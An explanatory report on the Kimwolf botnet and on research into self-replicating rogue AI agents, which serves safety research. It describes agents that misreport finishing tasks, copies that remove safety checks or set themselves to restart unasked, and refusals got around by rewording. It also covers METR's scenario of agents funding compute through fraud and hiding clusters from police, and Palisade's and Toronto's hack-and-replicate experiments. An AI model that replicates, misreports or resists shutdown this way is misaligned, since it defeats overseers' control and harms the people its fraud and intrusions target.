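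By January 2026, the security firm Synthient estimated that Kimwolf had infected more than 2 million devices, according to The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026). Most were in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. Synthient saw about 12 million IP addresses a week, or about six for every device. An earlier estimate by the Chinese firm XLab was 1.8 million devices in more than 220 countries. CyberInsider reports that at one point so many devices were looking up one of Kimwolf's control domains that it passed Google in a ranking of the most popular domains.

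The operators mostly used these devices quietly. More than 96% of the commands turned them into proxies for resale, according to ThaiCERT's *New "Kimwolf" Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025). The operators offered unlimited bandwidth for $1,400 a month, which buyers could use for advertising fraud, copying websites in bulk, or trying stolen passwords on other people's accounts. The operators also charged for installing apps on the boxes and carrying out flooding attacks.

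Those attacks were much larger than Mirai's. In November 2025, Kimwolf issued 1.7 billion attack commands in three days, according to Clubic's *Kimwolf, le botnet qui cible votre TV, mais aussi votre box internet*. One flood that month reached 29.7 terabits per second, a record at the time. Techzine attributes it to Kimwolf, while Clubic attributes it to Aisuru, but the two botnets shared control servers and for a time both ran on the same devices.

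In January 2026, Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot indicating that they had broken into the control panel of another botnet, Badbox 2.0, Krebs on Security reported. Badbox 2.0's software comes preinstalled on many TV boxes, so whoever controls its panel may gain many devices without infecting them one by one. Kimwolf's own devices accept only commands that carry its operators' digital signature, which makes it harder for a rival to take them over in the same way.

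Defenders disrupted Kimwolf's control domains twice in December 2025. The operators responded by publishing the locations of their control servers through the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company can edit or take offline. On 19 March 2026, the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than 3 million devices and carried out over 300,000 attacks, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*. The targets included US Defense Department websites (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). American authorities seized domains and virtual servers, and an arrest followed in May.

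Unit 42 found a seventh version of Kimwolf on 3 February, six weeks before the seizure. This version has a backup route to its control servers and launches floods that imitate traffic from ordinary web browsers. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) cites it as evidence of a rebirth after the seizure. Because the version is older than the seizure, it shows that the operators had prepared for a takedown, but doesn't show whether they recovered or how many devices they still control.

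The seventh version also no longer contains any code for finding or infecting other devices, so Kimwolf in its current form doesn't copy itself. Separate programs spread it, apparently because its operators found that more convenient. An AI agent trying to spread might also use separate programs, and defenders who looked only for programs that copy themselves would miss it.

### Which tasks can weak machines share?

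Flooding suits a botnet because the traffic from each device adds up. If N devices each send r megabits per second, the target receives N × r. The devices don't need to communicate with each other, and losing a thousand of them barely shrinks the flood. If 2 million devices produced the 29.7-terabit-per-second flood, each sent about 15 megabits per second on average.

Other tasks can be split among many devices for slightly different reasons. Searching for vulnerable devices and guessing passwords need only an occasional success, and a failed attempt uses almost no resources. Relaying traffic, faking advertisement views, copying websites and sending spam consist of many small jobs, each worth a little money. Weak AI agents would add tasks that need some judgement but still involve one victim at a time, such as running a romance scam or impersonating a customer to a bank. In these cases, twice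 as many devices or agents can do about twice as much, at least until they run out of victims or the victims become more careful.

A task whose steps depend on one another benefits much less from extra machines. If 5% of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, N machines finish it 1/(0.05 + 0.95/N) times as fast as one machine. This never exceeds 20, even with 2 million machines, so a single computer twenty times as fast as a TV box would do equally well. Planning a campaign, negotiating and responding to an opponent all have a large sequential part, because each decision depends on how the last one turned out. Some work, such as running a capable AI model, also needs more memory than a small device has, which is why Anthropic's study of small models replicating on household devices is relevant to what a Kimwolf-sized network could do.

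Even when a botnet has enough devices to knock a service offline, the disruption ends when the traffic stops. The attack on Dyn destroyed nothing on its customers' servers. To gain lasting control this way, an attacker would have to keep essential services down for months, or convince people that it could, while its targets adapted. After the flood in September 2016, Krebs on Security moved behind Google's defences, which had far more capacity. Attacking also exposes the devices that take part. When Mirai attacked the site again four days later, Google recorded 158,839 of the addresses involved in a single minute. Internet providers willing to act could use those addresses to find and disconnect the devices.

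## METR's estimate of how large a rogue agent population could grow

A television box hijacked by Kimwolf is far too small to run a capable AI model. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes describe a population of agents that pay for chips powerful enough to run one. The agents are "rogue", meaning that no human controls them. The researchers found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale, but thought it unclear whether the agents would become an important threat.

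### From a loose model to a self-supporting population

The scenario begins when a model's weights leave its developer's control. The developer may publish them, somebody may steal them, or the model may copy itself out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately releasing self-copying agents and an agent starting to copy itself on its own. Starting on its own would be harder for an agent built on one of the strongest models, because it would have to steal or recreate its own weights and might need specialised hardware to run them. An agent built on an open-weight model can download another copy.

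The agents then need computing power. In METR's scenario, they earn money, largely through fraud, and use it to buy or rent chips. Agents aren't legal persons and can't sign contracts in their own names, but Clymer and colleagues doubted that basic identity checks would stop them. The agents could also use gaming graphics cards, which the researchers estimated made up about 10% of the computing power then available for inference.

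If the agents earn more from their chips than the chips cost, they can use the surplus to buy more, and the population grows. It spreads across many hidden sites so that no single police raid can end it. In the last step, the population does serious harm, though people disagree about whether that could amount to a takeover.

### How much computing power fraud could buy

METR's main example of income is business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million would require a total market of $4 billion. The FBI received reports of about $2.9 billion in losses for 2023, and 5% of that is $145 million. METR's estimate therefore depends on fraud that victims didn't report or that happened outside the United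 States, though there is probably plenty of both.

Suppose an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip in 2024, rents for $2 an hour. (This price and the token figures below are round numbers for illustration, not METR's.) Renting one chip around the clock then costs 8,760 × $2 = $17,520 a year, so the agents could rent about 11,400 of them with $200 million a year. If they instead bought chips at $30,000 each, they would own about 6,700 after one year and 13,300 after two, not counting the cost of buildings and electricity.

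To estimate how much work the agents can do, we convert the number of chips into human-equivalents. One human-equivalent is the computing power the agents need to do the work of one human worker. Suppose each chip generates 1,000 tokens per second, shared among many agents, and the agents use 10 million tokens, including failed attempts, to do what a person does in an hour. A chip then generates about 605 million tokens a week, and the agents need 400 million to do a person's 40-hour week of work. Each chip therefore supplies about 1.5 human-equivalents, and 11,400 chips supply about 17,000.

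Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 17,000 |
| Agents win 1% of the fraud market, not 5% | 3,500 |
| A chip costs $4 an hour, not $2 | 8,600 |
| An hour of human work takes 1 million tokens | 173,000 |
| An hour of human work takes 100 million tokens | 1,700 |

The estimate is most sensitive to the number of tokens needed for an hour's work, because that number could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. It depends heavily on how often the agents fail. If failed attempts use as many tokens as successful ones, an agent that fails nine times in ten uses ten times as many tokens per finished job as one that always succeeds. A population of weaker agents therefore does less work in total for the same income. Weak agents also can't do some jobs with any number of tokens, and the conversion into human-equivalents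 is meaningless for those jobs.

The assumed 5% market share is also questionable. British police traced about $5 million a year to Emotet, which would rent 300 chips and supply about 450 human-equivalents. The agents would need almost forty times as much to reach $200 million. They would also compete with human criminals, who can use the same open-weight models for the same fraud and can open bank accounts much more easily. If the fraud became more common, companies would presumably check more payments by telephone before sending them.

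These totals are upper limits, and the agents might take a long time to reach them. The reproduction number applies here too, but to money instead of infections. Suppose a fraud takes a month to pay out and the agents spend everything they earn on renting chips. If each dollar of rent brings in two dollars, R is 2, and ten chips become 11,400 in about ten months. If each dollar brings in $1.10, the same growth takes about six years, and if it brings in 90 cents, the agents go broke. A modest change in the agents' earnings can therefore determine whether they multiply rapidly or die out, and we can only find out by experiment whether they can earn enough to cover their rent.

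### Finding the hidden clusters

The agents in METR's scenario would run on many separate groups of chips, called clusters, without central servers like the ones police seized from Emotet. Clymer and colleagues consulted specialists and concluded that agents could probably hide most of their clusters if they competently used known anonymity techniques.

Authorities would then have to find the clusters one by one, and the survivors could pay for replacements. If police found 900 of 1,000 clusters and the remaining 100 doubled every month, the population would be back to 1,000 in a little over three months. Most police operations against criminals don't have to be nearly as thorough, because arrested people stay in custody and their associates can't copy them.

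*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further than METR, claiming that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective, and that copies which hide better or earn more will replace the others. Such evolution is possible, but only if the copies differ in ways they pass on. Copies with identical weights could differ in their instructions or memory files, but selection would be slow unless those differences substantially affected survival.

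METR also assumes that the agents hide competently, which would be hard for weak agents. If each cluster had a 1% chance per month of giving itself away, independently of the others, police would find about ten of the 1,000 clusters each month, and a growing population could easily replace them. But identical copies share their habits, and a habit as recognisable as the odd field in Mirai's probes could expose most of the clusters at once. The agents might not identify that habit before police reached them.

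Authorities could also attack the population's income. Even a well-hidden cluster has to contact victims, collect money and pay for chips and electricity. In the example where a dollar of rent brings in $1.10, banks that blocked a fifth of the fraudulent payments would cut the return to 88 cents, and the population would start to shrink even if no one found a cluster. Blocking the same share would do much less to stop agents that double their money, since they would still get back $1.60 per dollar. The case for hidden clusters is therefore strongest for agents that are already good at making money.

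### Why METR gave replication lower priority

METR had helped to make autonomous replication a standard worry about AI, but it did not make replication its main evaluation threshold. Clymer and colleagues pointed out that the scenario requires many steps to succeed, such as the weights spreading, the agents obtaining a lot of computing power, and the agents surviving attempts to shut them down. If five such steps each had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before, all five would happen only 17% of the time. A 17% chance of disaster would be alarming, but needing so many steps makes the scenario a poor choice as the single test of whether a model is dangerous, particularly when people could use the same model to do harm directly.

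METR favoured evaluations of general autonomy and adaptation, meaning how well an agent completes long tasks and copes when something goes wrong. A rogue population, an agent that automates AI research and an agent that carries out a cyberattack would all need these abilities, so one set of measurements can give warning of several dangers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's 2026 finding that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months.

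The history of botnets supports this choice, because copying was the easy part for both the Morris worm and Conficker. A model that passed a test of copying its own files to another machine might therefore still be far from able to survive in the wild.

General measurements are also limited, because most tests of long tasks involve programming or research, and an agent could be good at those but bad at fraud, or vice versa. A score for general autonomy can't show whether R is above or below 1 for a population that has to pay for its own machines. That requires testing whether agents can earn money and keep their machines running, abilities close to those in METR's 2023 definition of ARA.

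### The 2024 assumptions in 2026

The first step has become easier because every model that completed the hacking and copying tests in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* is publicly available, so nobody has to steal a model to get that level of ability. The paper's researchers think that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents. But the agents still need hardware, and open weights help defenders and rival criminals as much as rogue agents.

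The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 H100-generation chips in 2024, so the 11,400 in the example come to about 2% of one customer's purchases that year. Companies have installed many more since, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be an obstacle. But the agents have to pay the market price, and legitimate customers have also been buying more computing power. The same income would support half as many agents if demand doubled the rent, and twice as many if better chips or more efficient models halved the cost of each token.

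The effect of identity checks is harder to judge. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule a year later. The rule could slow agents down, since each false identity would take work to create and might attract attention. But it was aimed mainly at foreign hackers and governments, and verifying a customer's identity doesn't establish that a human is giving the orders. The rule also wouldn't cover chips that the agents bought second-hand or rented in a country without a similar rule.

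Together, these changes make it easier for a rogue population to start. They are much weaker evidence about its eventual size, which still depends on how much the agents can earn and how many tokens they waste.

### Self-replication in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies

Several AI developers took up METR's early concern with replication in their policies on which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* traces Anthropic's discussion of replication to METR's work on ARA, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used similar threat models under the names "model autonomy" and "self-proliferation". Anthropic and OpenAI have since given replication less prominence in their policies.

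Under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, a model that showed various precursors of autonomous replication would be classed as ASL-3, the third of the company's AI Safety Levels, and would need stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the rule with a "checkpoint", which a model would reach if it could do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical commentary, calls this a downgrade and objects that Anthropic didn't explain it.

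According to the wording reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic still saw the checkpoint as a stage on the way to systems that might generate their own revenue and use it to run copies of themselves in large operations that are hard to shut down. METR published a very similar rogue population scenario a month later.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, according to the version history kept by Anthropic (2026). The edition that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out these thresholds:

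- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones.
- AI systems have enough access and independence in high-stakes settings that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a much higher chance of a later global catastrophe.
- AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself.

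None of these thresholds is defined by self-replication. A weak model might meet the first one, but for reasons unrelated to copying itself. The sabotage threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive assets, and Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies. A rogue agent renting chips under a false name is not trusted in this way. The research threshold is far above what weak agents can do, since one way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

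Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the same emphasis. The first threat model it analyses under autonomy is misalignment in high-stakes settings, and it judges catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. Anthropic protects its weights against theft, which would help to prevent the first step of METR's scenario whatever the thief intended, but it cannot protect other developers' weights. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace for the whole industry. This applies especially to replication, because a rogue population needs only one suitable model to escape.

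Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a "Research Category". OpenAI studies it and may make it a "Tracked Category" later, but has set no level of replication ability at which safeguards become compulsory. The three Tracked Categories, for which the company tests its models and prepares safeguards, are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Replication was previously part of a tracked category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI split that category up and wrote that the threat models for replication were not yet mature enough for tracking.

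OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The hidden clusters METR describes suggest that a rogue population would be very hard to remedy. The severity requirement is harder to meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Agents that stole $200 million a year would do about a thousandth of the minimum damage in dollars, so they would count as a severe danger only if they also did something much worse than fraud.

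OpenAI's definition of the category covers agents that survive, copy themselves, resist shutdown, gain resources and break the law to a severely harmful extent, but only if they do this without using abilities that belong to a Tracked Category. An agent that spread by skilled hacking would fall under cybersecurity instead. This affects which agents trigger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at the highest cybersecurity level, "Critical", which requires stronger safeguards. A weaker agent that rented its machines and funded itself through ordinary scams would not trigger safeguards in this way.

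thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejects the reasoning behind the change. He thinks that a company which defends only against dangers it can describe in detail is bound to fail, above all with autonomous replication. This is a fair objection to waiting for a mature threat model, because the developer may get its first detailed account from a population that already exists. But a threshold also has to specify what to measure and what to do when a model crosses it, and METR's calculation shows how hard that is. Two reasonable guesses about tokens can put the same population at 1,700 or 173,000 human-equivalents.

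OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It also covers resource-gathering. The framework divides the risk of losing control over a model into three tiers. One example for the highest tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while others actively try to stop it. But this tier is for models that outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects, which excludes weak agents by definition. OpenAI calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory.

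The legal threshold for harm is lower in this framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but the losses have to come from a single incident. Thousands of separate frauds by a scattered population of agents might never count as a single incident, even if the total losses passed $1 billion.

Government testers have tracked replication more closely. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates it as a precursor to AI systems evading human control, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Such tests can reveal the ability, but they don't oblige a developer to respond.

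Both companies' policies may change again soon. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach its threshold for AI-driven research and is considering an update to keep humans in control of developing new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

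## Laboratory tests of AI agents that copy themselves across networks

METR's scenario depends on agents that can install themselves on new machines. Researchers have tested that ability since 2023, and the tests have become much harder. In the earliest tests, agents attempted separate parts of the task. By May 2026, an agent could break into a computer on another continent, install a working copy of itself and leave the copy to attack the next machine. The researchers controlled all the machines and told the agents what to do, so the results are very weak evidence of what agents would do on their own.

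### Testing the pieces

In METR's 2023 test, agents completed only the easiest tasks. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since far stronger models have replaced the ones tested. But later testers kept METR's approach of breaking replication into smaller tasks, because a failed attempt at the whole job doesn't always show which part was too hard.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took this approach in 2025. UK AISI's *RepliBench* covers four abilities:

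- Obtaining weights: getting a copy of the model out of a controlled environment.
- Replicating onto computers: installing and running the model on new systems.
- Obtaining resources: getting the money or computing power that new copies need.
- Persistence: keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

METR left the theft of weights out of its definition of ARA, so RepliBench is more demanding in that respect. RepliBench divides the four abilities into 20 groups of tasks, with 86 tasks in all, though AISI's announcement also gives the total as 65.

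AISI tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or in 9 of them on the hardest versions. This standard is lenient, because an agent that succeeds in only 6.7% of independent attempts has about an even chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.933^10 ≈ 0.5). It suits a task like opening an account, where an agent can try again, but it is much too lenient for stealing guarded weights, where the first failure may set off an alarm.

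The models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable machine from a cloud company or sending a cryptocurrency payment. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they all failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching picture of a forged document. They also had trouble getting past realistic protections on model weights and setting up agents that would keep running.

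Clymer and colleagues at METR had doubted that basic identity checks would stop rogue agents. A simple check stopped the agents in AISI's test, but AISI expected better image generators to help agents pass. A rogue agent could also pay a person to pass the check. Some other low scores may not reflect a lack of ability, because models sometimes reported finishing a task when they had done nothing, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

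UK AISI cautioned that a model that can do each part of such a test may still fail to do them in sequence, though a model that can't do all the parts probably can't replicate.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that AISI's measure of replication ability rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. We would need to test the whole sequence of steps to know how close the agents were to replicating.

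### Copying onto an open machine

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could make complete copies of themselves. Of the 32 systems they tried, 11 succeeded. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At two bytes each, these take up 28 gigabytes, so the model needs far less hardware than the leading commercial models. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, succeeded in 70% of attempts.

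The agents already had access to the machine on which the copy would run, so they didn't have to break into anything, which makes the result easy to overrate. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red*, a commentary on a test of this kind, describes the copying as little more than using a command line to copy and run files, write simple scripts and check for errors. It reports that, for the test to count as a success, the new system had to work like the original, be separate from it and stay running. The commentary calls this ability rather trivial but accepts that the test plausibly proved it.

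Ordinary viruses have copied themselves for decades, and the Morris worm reached thousands of machines without any intelligence. An AI agent is in one respect worse at copying itself, since it has to find a computer powerful enough to run it and transfer tens of gigabytes there.

The reply is that although copying is trivial, a copy of an AI agent can work on problems that nobody foresaw, while a copy of the Morris worm could only repeat Morris's instructions. This seems right, but the agents in the Fudan test met few obstacles that called for such problem-solving. To find out whether problem-solving helps an agent spread, researchers had to add obstacles.

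### Breaking in before copying

Palisade Research, a security research lab, tested self-copying agents for the paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent on one computer received a single prompt telling it to take over a second computer and install an AI model there, along with the program that lets the model act. Each target ran a website into which the researchers had built one easily exploited flaw of four common types: hash bypass, template injection, SQL injection or broken access control.

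The agents had to find the flaw themselves, but the prompt named the machine to attack, and the targets had no firewall or intrusion detection. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models can't access theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table gives the results for the Qwen and Claude models on the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

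| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Made a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never made a working copy, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of its runs.

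Excluding refusals raises some models' success rates substantially. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and it succeeded in 19% of the remaining runs but only 7% of all runs. The researchers could often get around a refusal by describing the task differently, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The rates that exclude refusals therefore better indicate what a determined person could do with these models.

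The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months attracted the most attention. The table shows that it came from better copying rather than better hacking, at least on a target this easy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target every time but usually failed to transfer the model, which was about 119 gigabytes, or to get it running. Opus 4.6 was much better at this stage. The researchers blame most of the late failures on agents running out of working memory or file transfers taking too long, and don't count these as limits of ability. But an agent outside the lab would run into the same problems.

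For a population of weak agents, Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate matters more than Opus 4.6's 81%, because the Qwen model copied itself and needs only one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The sample is small, however, and 16 successes in 48 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 47%.

To test whether the copies could copy themselves, the researchers saved the state of a machine that Qwen3.5-122B had infected and started new runs from it, against a target with a different flaw. They then repeated the process. The success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. The copies broke in more often than the original had, but more of them failed to get a further copy running. Because each step began from a saved success, no agent had to succeed three times in a row, which would happen about once in a thousand tries at the measured rates.

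In another test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. Without further human help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, finding a different type of flaw each time. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. This proves that such a chain is possible, but one run is too few to estimate how often it would succeed. If each step had the model's earlier success rate of one in three, about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps without a retry.

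### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also built a public simulator that combines the copying times and success rates from the experiment. In its most extreme result, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The researchers call this figure an upper limit.

Growing from one copy to 13,000 takes 13.7 doublings, so the simulated population doubles about every 53 minutes, which is close to the time one successful copy took in the experiment. To keep this pace, every copy needs a new target as soon as it finishes with the last one, and that target must be reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. The researchers supplied such a target in the experiment, and the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of them.

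This matters a great deal, because another twelve hours of the same growth would produce 169 million copies (13,000 × 13,000). Guan, Blanchard and colleagues estimate in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four years. The simulated copies would outnumber those chips after about 21 hours, even if every chip were in an exposed and badly protected machine.

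The growth rule gives a rough idea of how scarcity would affect the agents' spread. The simulated rate corresponds to an infection rate b of about 19 per copy per day. The security firm Mandiant estimates that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. If they removed the agents as soon as they detected them, the removal rate c would be about 0.07 per day.

If agents spend so long looking for suitable machines that they spread at only 1% of the simulated rate, b is 0.19, R is about 2.7, and the population doubles every six days. At 0.2% of the simulated rate, b is 0.038, R is about 0.55, and the population dies out. So the same agents could multiply or die out depending on how often they find a suitable machine, which Palisade's researchers didn't measure. They think this search is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

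The simulated population has another advantage over a real one. The copies Opus made in the experiment were Qwen models, so a real population would spread at Qwen's success rate after the first generation, unless Opus kept doing the work from its developer's servers. Some outside experts were more worried about a nearer danger, criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques, and thought the scenario drew attention away from it (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

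### The Toronto worm

In June 2026 a team based mainly at the University of Toronto published a test with many more kinds of target. Mogensen (2026) notes in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper.

Guan and colleagues built an imitation company network of 33 virtual machines. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four imitated connected devices such as a printer and a camera. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. Some were well-known software flaws, including the one the WannaCry worm exploited in 2017, and others were ordinary mistakes such as default passwords or carelessly set permissions. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the worm's model had finished training.

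The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Models of this size lose track of long tasks and repeat attempts that have already failed, so the researchers wrapped it in a program that divided each attack into stages, kept notes, looked up published security flaws and made the model abandon an idea after repeated failures. Ready-made tools did most of the copying, because the model made too many mistakes when it wrote the copying commands itself. The worm therefore relied on a great deal of human engineering, and the experiment doesn't show that such a model could have built it.

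Older worms carry a fixed set of attacks, but this one examined each machine, guessed its weakness and wrote an attack to exploit it. If the guess was wrong, it tried another or left the machine for another copy to try later. The copies shared any passwords they found and avoided attacking the same machine at the same time.

#### How far it spread

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. On average, it took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and installed working copies on 20.4 (62%). The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure. That percentage seems to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses that the worm correctly identified, instead of by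 33.

Only 306 of the worm's 954 attempted attacks (32%) produced a new copy. The worm usually identified the weakness correctly but then made a mistake in the attack itself, such as a misplaced quotation mark. Repetition made up for many of these failures. On one Linux machine, for example, only 10 of 36 attempts succeeded, but the worm still captured the machine in 10 of 15 runs. A large number of attempts can replace ability in cases like this, because each failure did little to set the worm back and another copy could try something different.

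Repeated attempts helped much less against the most resistant machines. Five of the six with the lowest success rates ran web applications, and the sixth ran Windows. On the four hardest, the worm succeeded in 10 of 222 attempts. The model often wasted time on web pages it had hallucinated. However, the worm compromised one web application on the first attempt in every run.

The worm broke into the most resistant machine once in 54 attempts. At that rate, it would need about 37 independent attempts for an even chance of success, and it made fewer than four per run. More copies with more time might well have got in, provided that nobody noticed the failed attempts.

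The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The number of captured machines at first rose by roughly the same amount each day instead of doubling. This may be partly because each run had a roughly fixed amount of computing power for the model, so new copies added little. At about three machines a day, the worm would capture one or two in twelve hours, compared with 13,000 in Palisade's simulator.

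#### Running the model on captured machines

Guan and colleagues designed the worm to install its model on any captured machine with a suitable chip. Copies on weaker machines, such as the imitation camera, would send their prompts to a machine running the model. A worm that worked this way would not need an AI company, and its owner would pay nothing for each new infection.

The main runs did not include this step. The researchers had only 30 chips for 15 simultaneous experiments, so all the copies relied on a shared pool outside the imitation network. The researchers tested the step separately on the five machines that were supposed to have chips, and gave the worm full control of them at the start. It installed and ran its model in 22 of 32 attempts (69%), compared with a 94% success rate for ordinary copying without a local model.

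The worm has therefore completed each part of the cycle, but not the whole cycle in one run. This also affects the claim that the worm has no single point of failure. In the main runs, copies passed their queries back up the chain to the first machine. Disconnecting that machine would presumably have left all the copies unable to get answers, even if the design allows them to work without it.

An accident during the experiments gives better evidence that such a worm can be hard to remove. The researchers mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again. The researchers left this run out of their main results. In two other cases, a copy set itself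 to restart automatically if stopped, without being asked to.

### What adaptation changes

Patching a single flaw would barely slow a worm that can exploit many. Suppose there are 20 flaws, each independently affecting 2% of machines. A worm that can exploit only one of them can infect 2% of machines, and patching that flaw everywhere stops it. A worm that can exploit all 20 can infect 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, of machines. Patching one flaw everywhere lowers this to 32%, and defenders would have to eliminate 11 of the 20 to halve it.

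Adaptation thus gives a worm more machines to infect and makes each patch less effective. In the growth rule, each patch lowers b a little, whereas for Conficker a patch lowered it to zero on that machine unless the worm had another way in. The Toronto experiment supports this for a network whose machines have different weaknesses. It offers less evidence that the worm could find a second way into a machine after defenders closed the first, because most of the machines had only one planted route to full control.

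The worm could also exploit flaws that were not in its model's training data. It looked them up in published descriptions and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on the three machines with recent flaws. For two of the flaws, a single document with publicly available instructions was enough. Defenders often take weeks or months to install a patch, and a worm that reads the announcement can attack before they do. But the worm did not discover new flaws itself, and relied on people to publish them and, in these cases, to write down how to exploit them.

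This kind of adaptation is different from evolution, which needs copies that differ in ways they pass on. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) points out that copying a file of weights is exact, so a model that spreads only by copying its weights cannot evolve. He got tiny language models to evolve by having each one produce a program that trained its offspring, with occasional errors. But he found that having a large model teach its offspring is not yet technically or economically feasible.

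The program around the model can change even if the weights do not. Several of the Toronto agents edited the worm's code after an attempt failed, sometimes removing a safety check that had kept new copies from starting. If later copies inherited such edits, the useful edits could spread through the population. Guan and colleagues didn't test whether this would improve the worm over time.

For now, an AI worm adapts mainly through its model's reasoning, whereas Conficker and Emotet relied on their human operators. Reasoning is much faster than waiting for useful mutations, but every copy shares the model's weaknesses, such as the Toronto model's trouble with many web applications.

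Defenders can use the same reasoning. Mogensen quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor, as saying that AI can help fix hidden weaknesses as well as find them. Lie wasn't directly involved in the study, but its researchers thank him for feedback. Defenders have an advantage because they can inspect their own machines freely and with stronger models. But they also have to repair what they find without breaking anything, on machines they may have forgotten they own.

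### Defended networks, scarce chips and long periods

No one has yet tested these agents against people or programs trying to stop them. The Toronto network had no antivirus software or active firewall, and every machine could connect to every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Many companies divide their networks so that an intruder on one machine can't reach most of the rest.

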